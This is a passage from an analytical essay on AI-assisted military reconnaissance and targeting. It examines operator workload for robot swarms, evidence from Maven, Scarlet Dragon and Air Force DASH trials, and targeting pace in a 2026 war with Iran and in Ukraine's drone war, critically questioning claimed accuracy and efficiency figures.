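These numbers are upper limits. Seven such robots would keep the operator busy every second. If they needed help at random moments instead of in turn, some would wait a long time, as alerts do in an overloaded review queue. Operators also need time to recall what each robot was doing. If this adds ten seconds to every visit, the fan-out falls from seven to five.

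Somebody must also check what reconnaissance robots find. If each robot sends one alert per visit and the operator spends 53 seconds on it, as in the earlier example with ten times the imagery, the interaction time rises to 73 seconds and the operator can supervise only two robots. A better autopilot lets a robot run alone for longer but doesn't shorten the review.

Designers can let one operator manage more robots by having the operator command them in groups. An order to ten robots takes about as long to give as an order to one, so an operator who can manage seven robots might direct seven groups of ten. The robots must then divide the work among themselves and keep out of one another's way.

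### DARPA's swarm exercises

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried commanding robots by group in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which held six field exercises in mock towns on US military bases. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of one team's two swarm commanders during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), they conclude that one person can.

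The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and ordered tactics such as searching the outside of a building. Software picked suitable robots near the building, and the robots planned their own routes. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, she compared the commander's job to that of an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

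Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. An algorithm turned these readings into a workload score every five seconds. About 3 percent of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) indicated overload.

At times the commander was much busier than average. On 16 November the team tried to keep as many robots as possible moving in front of visitors, and 16 percent of the scores during the visit indicated overload. Many robots blocked one another after launch, so the commander had to free them and issue new orders. The longest overload lasted about three and a half minutes and came after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries. The robots needed the most attention when something had gone wrong, which would happen more often in a real battle.

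The 3 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model for visual workload, which one commander rated as the largest part of the work. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift. Stress raised heart and breathing rates, which probably made some scores too high. On 17 November, network failures kept the robots on the ground early in a shift, but scores from that period count towards the total. Both commanders had been with the project since 2017, so a soldier with a few weeks' training might find the work much harder.

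For reconnaissance, the most important simplification was the use of printed tags to represent weapons, enemies, civilians and intelligence. A robot's camera read the tag, and software looked up what it represented. Nobody had to decide whether a shape was a launcher or a lorry, so the exercise left out the review time that would reduce the fan-out most. Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked, but not what share of the tags they found.

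The claim about a single human covers only the commander. Other team members set up the robots, watched for safety hazards, ran the dispatching software and changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. To keep 80 drones flying on 15-minute batteries, the ground crew would have to change more than five batteries a minute.

Few studies have examined how swarm size affects operators. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* reports that the evidence so far suggests larger swarms feel harder to manage and demand more mental effort. It adds that too little work may make operators less vigilant. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge in which AI companies compete to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Voice commands may shorten interaction time, but they won't help a commander find out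 which of a hundred robots has failed.

### Robots at sea and on land

Robots at sea can often go much longer without attention. In 2021 the US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain to build a network of uncrewed vessels in the waters around the Middle East. Some are Saildrones, wind-driven boats with cameras and radar that can stay out for months. If such a boat runs alone for an hour and then needs two minutes of attention, one person could supervise 31 of them, according to the formula.

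*Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, an Atlantic Council report by Nurkin and Siegel (2023), presents the task force as an example of how the Pentagon can move from talking about human-machine teams to testing them. Nurkin and Siegel write that in such networks, uncrewed sensors let a few crewed ships watch a larger area, and software looks for unusual movements and helps commanders decide which to investigate first.

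Unusual movements are common, however, and most are innocent, so false reports will probably outnumber real ones, as they did for the launcher detector. A navy with three patrol ships nearby could follow up only some of the reports. Outsiders would need to know how many real threats the network found and missed, and how many trips were wasted, to judge it, and the Navy has made little of this public.

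An opponent can seize an uncrewed sensor. In August 2022 an Iranian ship began towing a US Navy Saildrone in the Gulf, and released it after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. The Navy got it back only because a crewed ship was close enough to intervene. Keeping crewed ships within reach of the sensors limits how thinly the Navy can spread those ships.

The fan-out formula assumes that a robot left alone either does its job or waits. In one test Manson describes, a crewed boat was towing an autonomous boat out to sea when the towed boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode. It tipped the tow boat's captain into the water and then turned towards him. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures. A person supervising 31 vessels would probably have noticed such an error too late.

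Robots need help more often on land because of obstacles. Since about 2023, the US Army has experimented with what it calls human-machine integrated formations, in which robots go ahead of the infantry so that a machine meets the opponent first. Losing a robot is far better than losing a soldier, but controlling a robot takes attention. A platoon that assigns two soldiers to control four robots gains sensors but loses two people who would otherwise be watching their surroundings. Public accounts of the experiments mostly describe equipment and tactics, and seldom compare such a platoon with one without robots.

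### Twenty people and a 2003 targeting cell

Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, produced the best-known result from a targeting staff. The series began in 2020 as a table-top exercise, and the corps now holds it three times a year, according to the U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*. One of the corps's generals said in a conference speech reported by MeriTalk (2024) that the original purpose was to use AI to search wide areas for potential targets and to send those targets digitally to a unit that could fire.

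OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early trial in the summer of 2020. Software scanned satellite pictures and picked out a decommissioned tank. After soldiers confirmed the target, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The trial showed that the link from picture to weapon worked, but because it used only one known tank, it could not show how often the software would pick the wrong object.

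Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps later matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which handled targets that might soon move or disappear. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. It had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps's cell had about 20.

Her report gives no numbers for the performance that the corps matched, such as targets per day, minutes per target or mistaken identifications. It is about how the Army developed the software, and she thought it inappropriate to publish details of a system still in use. She and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, many of whom had helped build the system, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The finding therefore depends largely on participants' accounts.

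The two staff numbers may also cover different jobs. The 2,000 counted for 2003 seem to include people who supported the cell, while the later 20 includes only those in it. Engineers from the software companies worked beside the soldiers during the exercises, and at least 21 companies contributed to the system. If the first count includes the people who prepared the data and the second leaves them out, part of the reduction in staff came from moving work elsewhere.

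A large saving in staff is still plausible. If Cukor was right that gathering data took 97 percent of analysts' time, and this applied to all 2,000 people in 2003, software that did all the gathering would leave work for 60. Something else, such as faster analysis or an easier workload, would have to explain the drop from 60 to 20.

The corps quite possibly had an easier workload than the 2003 cell, because it fired at practice targets that the organisers had chosen. The 2003 cell worked in a war, where its targets were trying to hide, its mistakes could kill civilians and its staff had to keep going for weeks. Satellites, communications and weapons had also improved over the 20 years between them, so the corps might have needed fewer people even without AI.

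CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of what Maven adds to productivity, and says the system has by all accounts improved dramatically since those exercises. The newer public figures mostly concern speed. By August 2024 the corps could pass a target digitally in under a minute, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. That figure measures how long a target takes to reach a firing unit, and a wrong target can be sent just as quickly. A later exercise, Scarlet Dragon 26-1, again tested the connection when a crew received target data through Maven while loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft.

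Probasco's interviews contain some evidence about human oversight. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy decline. These crews were not too dependent on the software to question it. But people in an exercise can usually find out what was really there, and the developers may be in the same room. In a war, a crew might see only that the number of alerts had fallen.

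### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, companies and a military software team spent about two weeks building tools with help from the officers who would use them. The trials concerned planning, not sensing, and took place in simulated battles. The published results are initial findings that the Air Force itself announced.

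The first trial had the clearest design. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that officers worked through one scenario without machine help and then a similar one with the new tools. The tools helped them decide which actions, such as a strike or a rescue, were possible, permissible and desirable for a given object. With the tools, average decision time fell to a seventh. The software generated three times as many valid solutions as people did, and its errors were on par with theirs.

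Because everyone did the unaided scenario first, practice may explain part of the gain. The Air Force could have checked this by having half the crews start with the tools. The phrase "on par" is also ambiguous. If the software and the officers had the same error rate, three times as many valid solutions would come with three times as many errors.

In DASH 2, the software chose weapons for targets already identified. It made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as teams without it, and was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

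That is about 300 solutions per problem, and an officer who tried to read all 6,000 in the same hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. More options help only if software also sorts them. The officer then chooses among the few at the top of the list and may never see a better one further down. In one case, only 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid. The department says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent, but testing that prediction would require a new set of problems.

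The task in DASH 3, in September 2025, was to produce complete courses of action, such as a route for a bomber with the refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming aircraft to support it. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that machines did this up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

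This compares the best machine with typical people. Seven teams took part, and the best of seven scores is usually partly luck. If all seven systems produced valid plans 85 percent of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 93 percent, even though the systems were equally good. Henley does not say how many plans the judges scored or who the judges were, so outsiders cannot tell how much luck contributed. The machines' lead over people is probably too large to be luck alone.

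The human result is also surprising, because trained officers took 19 minutes and more than half their plans were invalid. Either the task is extremely hard or the scoring rejected plans that officers would have corrected as they went along. If the scoring was the cause, the machines' advantage would probably be smaller in an operation, where planners can normally make corrections.

A machine's plan also seems to need checking, since one participant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. If an officer spends five minutes checking a plan that took one minute to generate, the team still needs only six minutes instead of 19. The participant began the trial sceptical and came to trust the tools more. The published results do not cover whether she also became quicker to spot a bad plan, so it is unclear whether her greater trust was good for her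 decisions.

The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects themselves, such as the closure of an airfield. They also watched for hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI outputs) and observed none. If they had checked 300 outputs, finding none would still be consistent with a true hallucination rate of up to about 1 percent.

A good plan cannot correct a reconnaissance mistake. In the earlier example with two independent sensors, 63 percent of confirmed alerts were real launchers. If planning software produced valid plans 97 percent of the time, about 61 percent of confirmed alerts would lead to a valid plan against a real launcher. Raising the share of valid plans to 100 percent would add about two percentage points, while better recognition could add far more.

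### How often the software recognises a target

According to *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, earlier image-analysis software was so sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain that it strengthened a belief that only human analysts could reliably interpret complex scenes. Maven's developers hoped newer methods would do better. The few published results show that the software was useful but less accurate than people, at least until 2024.

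In tests whose results became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. Maven's figure is no higher than its initial figure in the 2017 field trial, but this does not show whether the software improved, because the trial and the later tests may have used different sensors, targets and definitions of a correct answer. The margins of error depend on the number of objects in each test. With 50 objects, they would be about 14 percentage points either way for the software and 10 for the analysts.

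Software can find more targets than analysts even when it is less accurate. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly through a collection of images and the analysts have time to look at a tenth of them. If they recognise 84 percent of the tanks in those images, they find 84. Software that searches every image and recognises 60 percent finds 600. If the analysts then reviewed the software's alerts and recognised 84 percent of the real tanks among them, they would confirm 504. But they could do this only if the false alerts left them enough time for the review, and the published percentages do not include a false-alarm rate.

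The gap between people and software probably widens in unfamiliar places. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. As in Shaya's radar experiments, the software seems to have learned partly from the background.

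Engineers can often fix such a failure if they have suitable pictures. Manson says that the US staff supporting Ukraine in early 2022 collected more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight. According to the review, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. At one image a minute each, 17 people could label them all in a ten-hour night. Collecting the images may take much longer, especially if an opponent hides new equipment until a war starts.

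More recently, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the recognition part of Maven, said that analysts had sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with the software's help, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. Analysts can do that by working more efficiently or by looking less carefully, and only a check against known answers would show which they did.

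Recognition on board a drone has proved harder still. In the March 2026 interview, Manson said that it had not worked on the autonomous drones the Pentagon was developing for a possible war with China. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms from satellite pictures and trained them on data about Chinese ships. In a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025, the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. The project then ran into trouble, partly because the developers delivered algorithms late and struggled to fit them to several kinds of drone.

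People told Manson that the armed forces would accept more errors at sea than in a city because civilian ships would have time to leave a declared war zone. Software would then only need to detect a ship, not identify it. That is a much easier technical problem, but the approach assumes that every civilian crew has received the warning and been able to act on it. Friendly vessels could also still be hit, as Bateman and Manson acknowledge.

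### Scorekeepers and opponents

The companies and military services that ran these trials had reasons to want good results, since the companies hoped for contracts and the services wanted support for their programmes. The Air Force reduced this problem in DASH 2 by having a research unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collect the data on operators. In the Maven programme, the company MORSE tested the software continuously during development. Both arrangements separated the testers from the companies that wrote the software, but the testers still worked for the programme or the service, and outsiders cannot check their data.

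The Pentagon's inspector general, a more independent reviewer, examined Project Maven in 2022 and found that the team had monitored and managed its contracts successfully. It mainly recommended that the team document its procedures. According to Probasco, the review was about contract management, so it does not show how often the software recognised the right object.

What commanders reward also affects the result. General Michael Kurilla, who then led the 18th Airborne Corps, judged the developers by how efficiently the corps could target rather than whether they met a development schedule. This kept them working on something soldiers needed. But a staff can become more efficient at targeting while making more mistakes if nobody counts the mistakes.

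DASH counted invalid plans, but a single percentage doesn't show how serious the errors were. A plan is invalid if it sends an aircraft without enough fuel or a missile towards friendly troops. An officer would probably catch the fuel error when the crew calculated its fuel, but the missile error might go unnoticed until the missile landed. A system with 97 percent valid plans could therefore be more dangerous than one with 90 percent if its errors were worse or harder to see.

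None of the published results measures performance against an opponent who was free to deceive the software. OFFSET came closest, since DARPA's staff changed some tags between shifts and hostile tags could disable robots, but DARPA had chosen tags that the cameras could read easily. In the earlier launcher example, good decoys more than halved the precision of doubly confirmed alerts, so a trial without decoys could make a headquarters look more than twice as accurate as it would be in war.

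A trial could include such an opponent at moderate cost. One group would hide real vehicles and set out decoys, earning points for every missile the headquarters wasted. A second group, independent of the developers and the headquarters, would record the true positions, score every alert against them, and count the vehicles that nobody found. Only half the staffs would use the software, but all would have the same sensors and the same amount of time.

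The Pentagon has not always made good use of the trials it already runs. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the effort to connect the services' sensors and weapons, in which Maven now plays a large part. According to CSIS, the auditors found that the department had yet to set concrete goals and track progress towards them, that the services were duplicating one another's work, and that they had limited awareness of the lessons from experiments.

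## Machine-speed reconnaissance in the wars in Iran and Ukraine

In a war, unlike most exercises, the opponent hides its vehicles, builds decoys and shoots back. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the attackers had satellites, drones and control of the air, while Iran could see much less. If faster sensing wins the initiative, they should have won it more easily than either army in Ukraine, where both sides watch the same strip of land with thousands of cheap drones.

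### Counting targets in Iran

US Central Command used the Maven Smart System to plan its strikes. Official totals give a rough idea of the pace.

| Period | US targets struck by its end | Average per day within it |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours 25 to 100 | nearly 2,000 | 320 |
| Rest of the first 10 days | more than 5,000 | 510 |
| Days 11 to 38 | more than 13,000 | 290 |

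The military announced the first three totals. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* quotes the 100-hour figure from Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports the ten-day figure. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) attributes the last total to a White House count of 8 April, while Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, attributes it to Central Command as of 9 April. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* describes a steady pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after day 10, which is close to the average in the table's last row.

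Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) explains that armed forces variously publish numbers of targets, strikes and munitions, and that one target may take several strikes and one strike several bombs. Even target counts differ for Israel's first day of strikes, with CSIS giving more than 750 and Airwars citing an Israeli announcement of 500. The pace was still exceptional on any of these counts. By comparison, the US-led coalition against the Islamic State group took six months to hit about 3,000 targets.

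Maven could also process far more targets than US forces struck. GZERO Media cites Katrina Manson's figures that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. At the higher rate, it could have processed 190,000 targets in 38 days, nearly 15 times as many as US forces struck. After the first day, the average number struck stayed well below even the older system's 1,000 a day. The extra capacity from language models therefore can't explain the sustained pace, unless staff had to process several candidates for each target struck. They may have done so, because "process" could mean anything from summarising a report to completing a strike plan.

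The language model's role is disputed in other ways. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) says press accounts appear to have wrongly described what Claude did in Maven. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, Claude did not handle geospatial tasks such as identifying objects, which leaves that work to the older computer-vision models.

### What the software contributed

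Staff had done much of the targeting work before the war. According to The Economist, when Central Command prepares a campaign, its intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets. Specialists match weapons to the targets, and lawyers review them. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff break the plan into orders, typically looking two days ahead. Defense One (2026) says Maven is useful because it shortens at least some of these stages.

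On the opening day, US forces worked from a long-standing target list, according to CSIS. Israel brought its own bank of thousands of targets, which astonished the American planners. The Israeli armed forces said they had worked with the US military "for thousands of hours" on a shared bank, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Software can speed up such preparation, but speed matters less when planners have plenty of time. A staff with a year to prepare 1,000 targets has to finish about three a day.

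Once the war starts, faster software can increase the number of targets ready to strike, but not the number that aircraft and weapons can reach. CSIS attributes most of the changes in pace to aircraft and weapons. Strikes slowed after the first day, probably because Central Command was saving its scarce long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. They picked up again between days 7 and 10, when Iran's air defences were weak enough for aircraft to fly over much of the country and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each. At one weapon per target, striking 400 targets a day would cost $1.4 billion with the missiles and less than $40 million with the bombs. After day 10, aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The supply of targets also became a limit because staff had to find new ones, confirm them and plan each attack.

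In Operation Rough Rider, a 52-day campaign in 2025, the United States hit just over 1,000 Houthi targets in Yemen, or slightly fewer than 20 a day, according to Airwars. The average pace in Iran was about 18 times as high, although the same headquarters ran both campaigns and already had Maven during the first. Klare dates the addition of Claude to late 2024, before Rough Rider. Maven improved between the campaigns, but probably not eighteenfold, and the rest of the difference must come from factors such as the number of aircraft, the number of targets worth bombing and the orders from Washington.

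CSIS's explainer on Maven calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but doesn't explain how it chose the baseline. Guided weapons must account for some of any such increase. The United States flew about 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day of serious fighting in the 1991 Gulf War, according to The Economist, and Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* puts the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours of that war at over 150. That is up to nine sorties per target. In the first 100 hours in Iran, US forces used little more than one munition per target. The comparison is rough, because planners can count an airfield as one target or as twenty buildings, but aircraft that seldom need a second attempt can hit far more targets whatever software their headquarters uses.

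The case for the software is stronger in the weeks that followed, because prepared target lists run down as a war goes on. Israeli generals complained of running out of targets during the 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. Before October 2023, the Israeli air force would run out of targets of military value even at 100 to 200 strikes a day, according to reporting by the magazine +972 that Airwars cites. With a target-generating system called Habsora, it then averaged about 478 targets a day in Gaza for more than three weeks. Looser standards for what counted as a target could have produced the same increase. An Israeli source told The Economist that AI will also help generate targets for an officer who mainly wants more of them and cares less about who gets hurt.

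Software probably also saved a lot of labour. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the 18th Airborne Corps, said a classified study found that a tenth of the staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war. A European general told The Economist that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped for 3,000. Neither man gave an error rate. If they are right about the workload, Central Command would have needed many more people to keep up several hundred strikes a day for five weeks without Maven. It might still have managed the opening day without Maven, since it had years to prepare for it.

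### Shortages of munitions and targets

Producing targets faster uses up weapons faster. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley acknowledged that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations around a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. The Pentagon is now adding supply-chain and readiness data to Maven.

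In its public demonstrations, Maven ranks weapons for one target at a time, and choices that make sense for each target can together empty the stockpile. Suppose a force has 600 long-range missiles, receives two new ones a day, and follows the software's recommendation to use one on each of 50 targets a day. Even if the missile is the weapon that would arrive soonest every time, the force would run out in less than two weeks. A planner considering the whole campaign would use slower weapons on some of the early targets and save missiles for later ones.

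A commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, reports that more than 5,000 munitions were used in the first 96 hours and warns that some, especially long-range interceptors and precision strike weapons, were nearing exhaustion. Interceptors shoot down incoming missiles, so better target-finding cannot directly replace them. In July General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Trump that dwindling supplies could leave US personnel and allies exposed, according to Güngör's *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets* (2026). The administration denied that the stockpile had run down. Cooper thought that larger attacks on Iran's launchers could make up for a shortage, according to Ynet's *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open*, but that would require finding the launchers before they fired.

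Central Command also ran short of targets, though in a narrower sense than some reports suggest. In July, after two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper said the designated targets were "mostly exhausted". O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, applies the remark to Iran as a whole, while Güngör links it to the campaign around the strait. About 20 percent of the targets originally planned for Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the war's first phase, had still not been destroyed, according to Mail.ru's *Глава CENTCOM обозначил дальнейшие шаги по ударам по Ирану*, a Russian report relaying the Wall Street Journal. Hitting them would have meant returning to full-scale war.

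### Results by December 2026

The first weeks brought large tactical gains. Air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and US aircraft soon flew over the country with little opposition. Iran had fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones by day 4, according to CSIS. From day 5 it averaged 33 missiles and 94 drones a day, according to RUSI. Israel's military said 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action by day 16.

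If that claim is accurate, it is the best evidence so far that a side with air supremacy can suppress launchers like the one at the edge of the wood. The fall in Iranian fire doesn't prove the claim, though, because Iran may also have been saving missiles and keeping launchers out of danger, as CSIS notes. Launchers can also return to action. Strikes blocked the entrances to some underground missile sites, but satellite images later showed that Iran had cleared the debris from several, according to NDTV's *Trump Claimed US 'Destroyed' Iran's Weapons. It Still Has 2,500 Missiles*.

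In April the White House claimed that Iran's missile arsenal and production capacity had been "razed". By November a US intelligence assessment put the arsenal at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*. A Western official said Iran was producing up to 50 missiles a month. At that rate it would have built about 350 between April and November, so most of its missiles must have survived the bombing unless production was much faster at some point. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, cautioned that confidence in such estimates can be extremely low even with all the classified information. US sensors could monitor the surface of Iran for months and still not establish how many missiles were underground.

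The US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed in October that Iran was using space-based intelligence to help target American bases, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon's Own Intel Undercuts Claims Of Space Superiority Over Iran*, which also points to Iran's growing reliance on Chinese and Russian satellite technology. Because bases don't move, images several days old may be good enough to target them. Iranian jamming also disrupted satellite navigation around the strait. The United States moved some of its equipment from Gulf bases to Israel, which officials considered safer.

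Just Security judges that the opening attack moved much faster than Iran could decide how to respond. However, no follow-on operation was ready to exploit the confusion, so the advantage soon faded. The coalition had also hit its most valuable targets first. Killing Khamenei used up much of the threat that might have won concessions, and made Iran's leaders see the war as a fight for survival. His son succeeded him, and the Revolutionary Guard kept its authority.

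Iran's leaders then shifted the contest to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. They needed only a believable threat to a few ships, since crews and insurers would then keep others away. In July, after Iran attacked ships using a route near Oman, the United States bombed for two weeks and paused. It announced another round of bombing on 2 August. Only five vessels crossed the strait on 4 November, by one maritime intelligence firm's count. According to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*, Iran claimed on 3 December that another tanker had struck a mine, and a US blockade of Iranian shipping had by then turned back 163 vessels.

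The United States could still choose when and where to bomb, but it was responding to Iranian moves in the strait, which months of faster targeting had not reopened. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A slower campaign might well have gone worse, since Iran could have fired more missiles before losing its launchers. The blockade also forces Iran to react. Trump calls the blockade the best in naval history and says he could end the war quickly.

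### Sensor networks in Ukraine

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has controlled the air over the front the way the United States did over Iran, so small drones do most of the reconnaissance. Quadcopters hover near the front line, while fixed-wing drones fly deeper and stay up for hours. A crew that finds a vehicle may attack it within minutes using an armed drone, which also serves as a sensor because it carries a camera.

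Ukrainian crews share what they find through Delta, a digital map that serves much the same purpose as Maven's. Volunteers from a drone group called Aerorozvidka began building it after Russia's first invasion, in 2014, and the government formally adopted it in early 2023. When a crew marks a launcher on the map, other units can see it on a laptop or phone, along with satellite pictures and reports from soldiers and civilians. A companion program, Avengers, searches drone video for vehicles. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that the program was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. The ministry did not say what share of the detections were correct, and the total can include the same tank many times unless the software merges repeated sightings.

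US forces also gave Ukraine information from Maven. A US general called the conflict Maven's "laboratory", according to Vision of Humanity, but the version Ukraine received lacked the most advanced functions and did not supply precise targeting data. Ukraine's results are therefore weak evidence of how the full American system performs.

Ukraine listens for the engines of Russia's long-range attack drones to warn of their approach. By 2024, its Sky Fortress network had roughly 10,000 microphones on poles and masts, each costing a few hundred dollars. Spaced evenly across the country's 600,000 square kilometres, they would be about 8 kilometres apart. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would pass one every 2 minutes and 40 seconds, and detections from a few sensors in sequence would show its course. A gun crew 60 kilometres further along would have 20 minutes to prepare. The crew could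 not aim by sound alone, because noise from 5 kilometres away takes about 15 seconds to arrive, and the drone moves some 700 metres in that time. Operation Igloo White used the same principle in Laos, but an attack drone's engine is easier to recognise than a lorry on a jungle road, and a gunner can usually see whether the warning was right.

Ground robots do less of the reconnaissance because their cameras sit low and hills and buildings block their radio links. Both armies use them mostly to carry ammunition, lay mines and bring back the wounded, so that soldiers don't have to cross open ground. According to Vision of Humanity, Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces have captured a Russian position using only robots and drones, and has announced assault units that combine drones, ground robots and infantry. A single success shows that such an attack is possible, but an army deciding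 whether to copy it would learn more from how many attempts failed and how long the robots could have held the position.

Russia has similar sensors but no shared map that matches Delta, and its units have relied heavily on commercial messaging apps to share what they see. Its main reconnaissance drones include the fixed-wing Orlan-10 and several models from the company Zala. They often work with the Lancet, an attack drone that dives onto its target. The reconnaissance drone finds a gun or launcher, guides the Lancet to it and films the result. Vision of Humanity reports that Lancets have carried out more than 4,000 strikes on Ukrainian equipment since July 2022. It also describes a newer version that runs object recognition on board and can choose targets from preset categories, but nobody has published how often this version chooses correctly.

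Ukraine's defence minister said that Ukrainian drones killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, or about 20,000 a month. Vision of Humanity reports figures for March 2026 that attribute 96 percent of 35,551 Russian casualties, or about 34,000, to drones. If both figures are right, the monthly toll from drones was about 70 percent higher than the 2025 average. But both are Ukrainian claims about Russian losses. Ukraine also awards units points for filmed hits, and units can exchange the points for equipment, so drone crews have more reason and more means to document casualties than artillery crews do.

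### Moving under observation

By 2025 drones had made a zone stretching 15 kilometres or more behind each side's front line dangerous for vehicles. A simple model shows why soldiers then began to walk. Suppose the opponent finds and hits an exposed vehicle after m minutes on average, with the same risk in every minute. The chance of crossing safely in t minutes is

chance of crossing = e^(−t / m)

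where e is about 2.718. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour takes 22.5 minutes to cross 15 kilometres. If m is 30 minutes, it gets through 47 percent of the time, and its driver completes a return trip only 22 percent of the time. Two soldiers on foot need nearly four hours for the same distance. They have the lorry's 47 percent chance only if they are ten times as hard to find and hit, which might be true among trees or in fog.

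If faster sensing and striking cut m from 30 minutes to 15, the lorry's chance of completing a one-way crossing drops to 22 percent. The change hurts whichever side is moving, so if both sides make the same improvement, attacking becomes harder for both. Defenders already under a roof lose much less, but they still need food, ammunition and relief, which is why supply robots are valuable.

Russian commanders increasingly sent infantry forward in groups of two or three, sometimes on motorcycles, to slip between Ukrainian positions and gather behind them. Throughout 2025 Russia decided where most of the large attacks took place, and in that sense it held the initiative, though outside estimates put its gains that year at less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory. That initiative is hard to attribute to faster reconnaissance, because Russia also had more soldiers to lose and powerful glide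 bombs, and Ukraine had the better shared map.

Surprise is still possible. In August 2024 Ukraine sent several brigades into Russia's Kursk region, where the border was thinly held. Ukraine kept the plan secret even from many of its own officers, and its forces jammed or shot down Russian drones as they advanced. They took hundreds of square kilometres within two weeks and lost most of them by the following spring. Russian sensors may well have recorded some of the preparations, but detecting vehicles near a border doesn't establish that they are about to cross it. Russian commanders were not expecting an attack there, which Boyd would have called a failure of orientation.

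Weather can also make surprise possible. In November 2025, Russian troops drove into the city of Pokrovsk under thick fog, when Ukrainian drones could see little. Soldiers wait for such days, which is good evidence that observation holds them back in clear weather.

### Jamming, decoys and cover

Russia and Ukraine have each tried to jam the other's drones. British researchers estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely because Russian jammers cut the links between drones and their pilots. Pilots responded by changing radio frequencies, and engineers added software that locks onto a target and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest. According to Vision of Humanity, Ukraine's newest drones navigate by matching camera images to the terrain, so they don't need a satellite signal or a radio link to a pilot.

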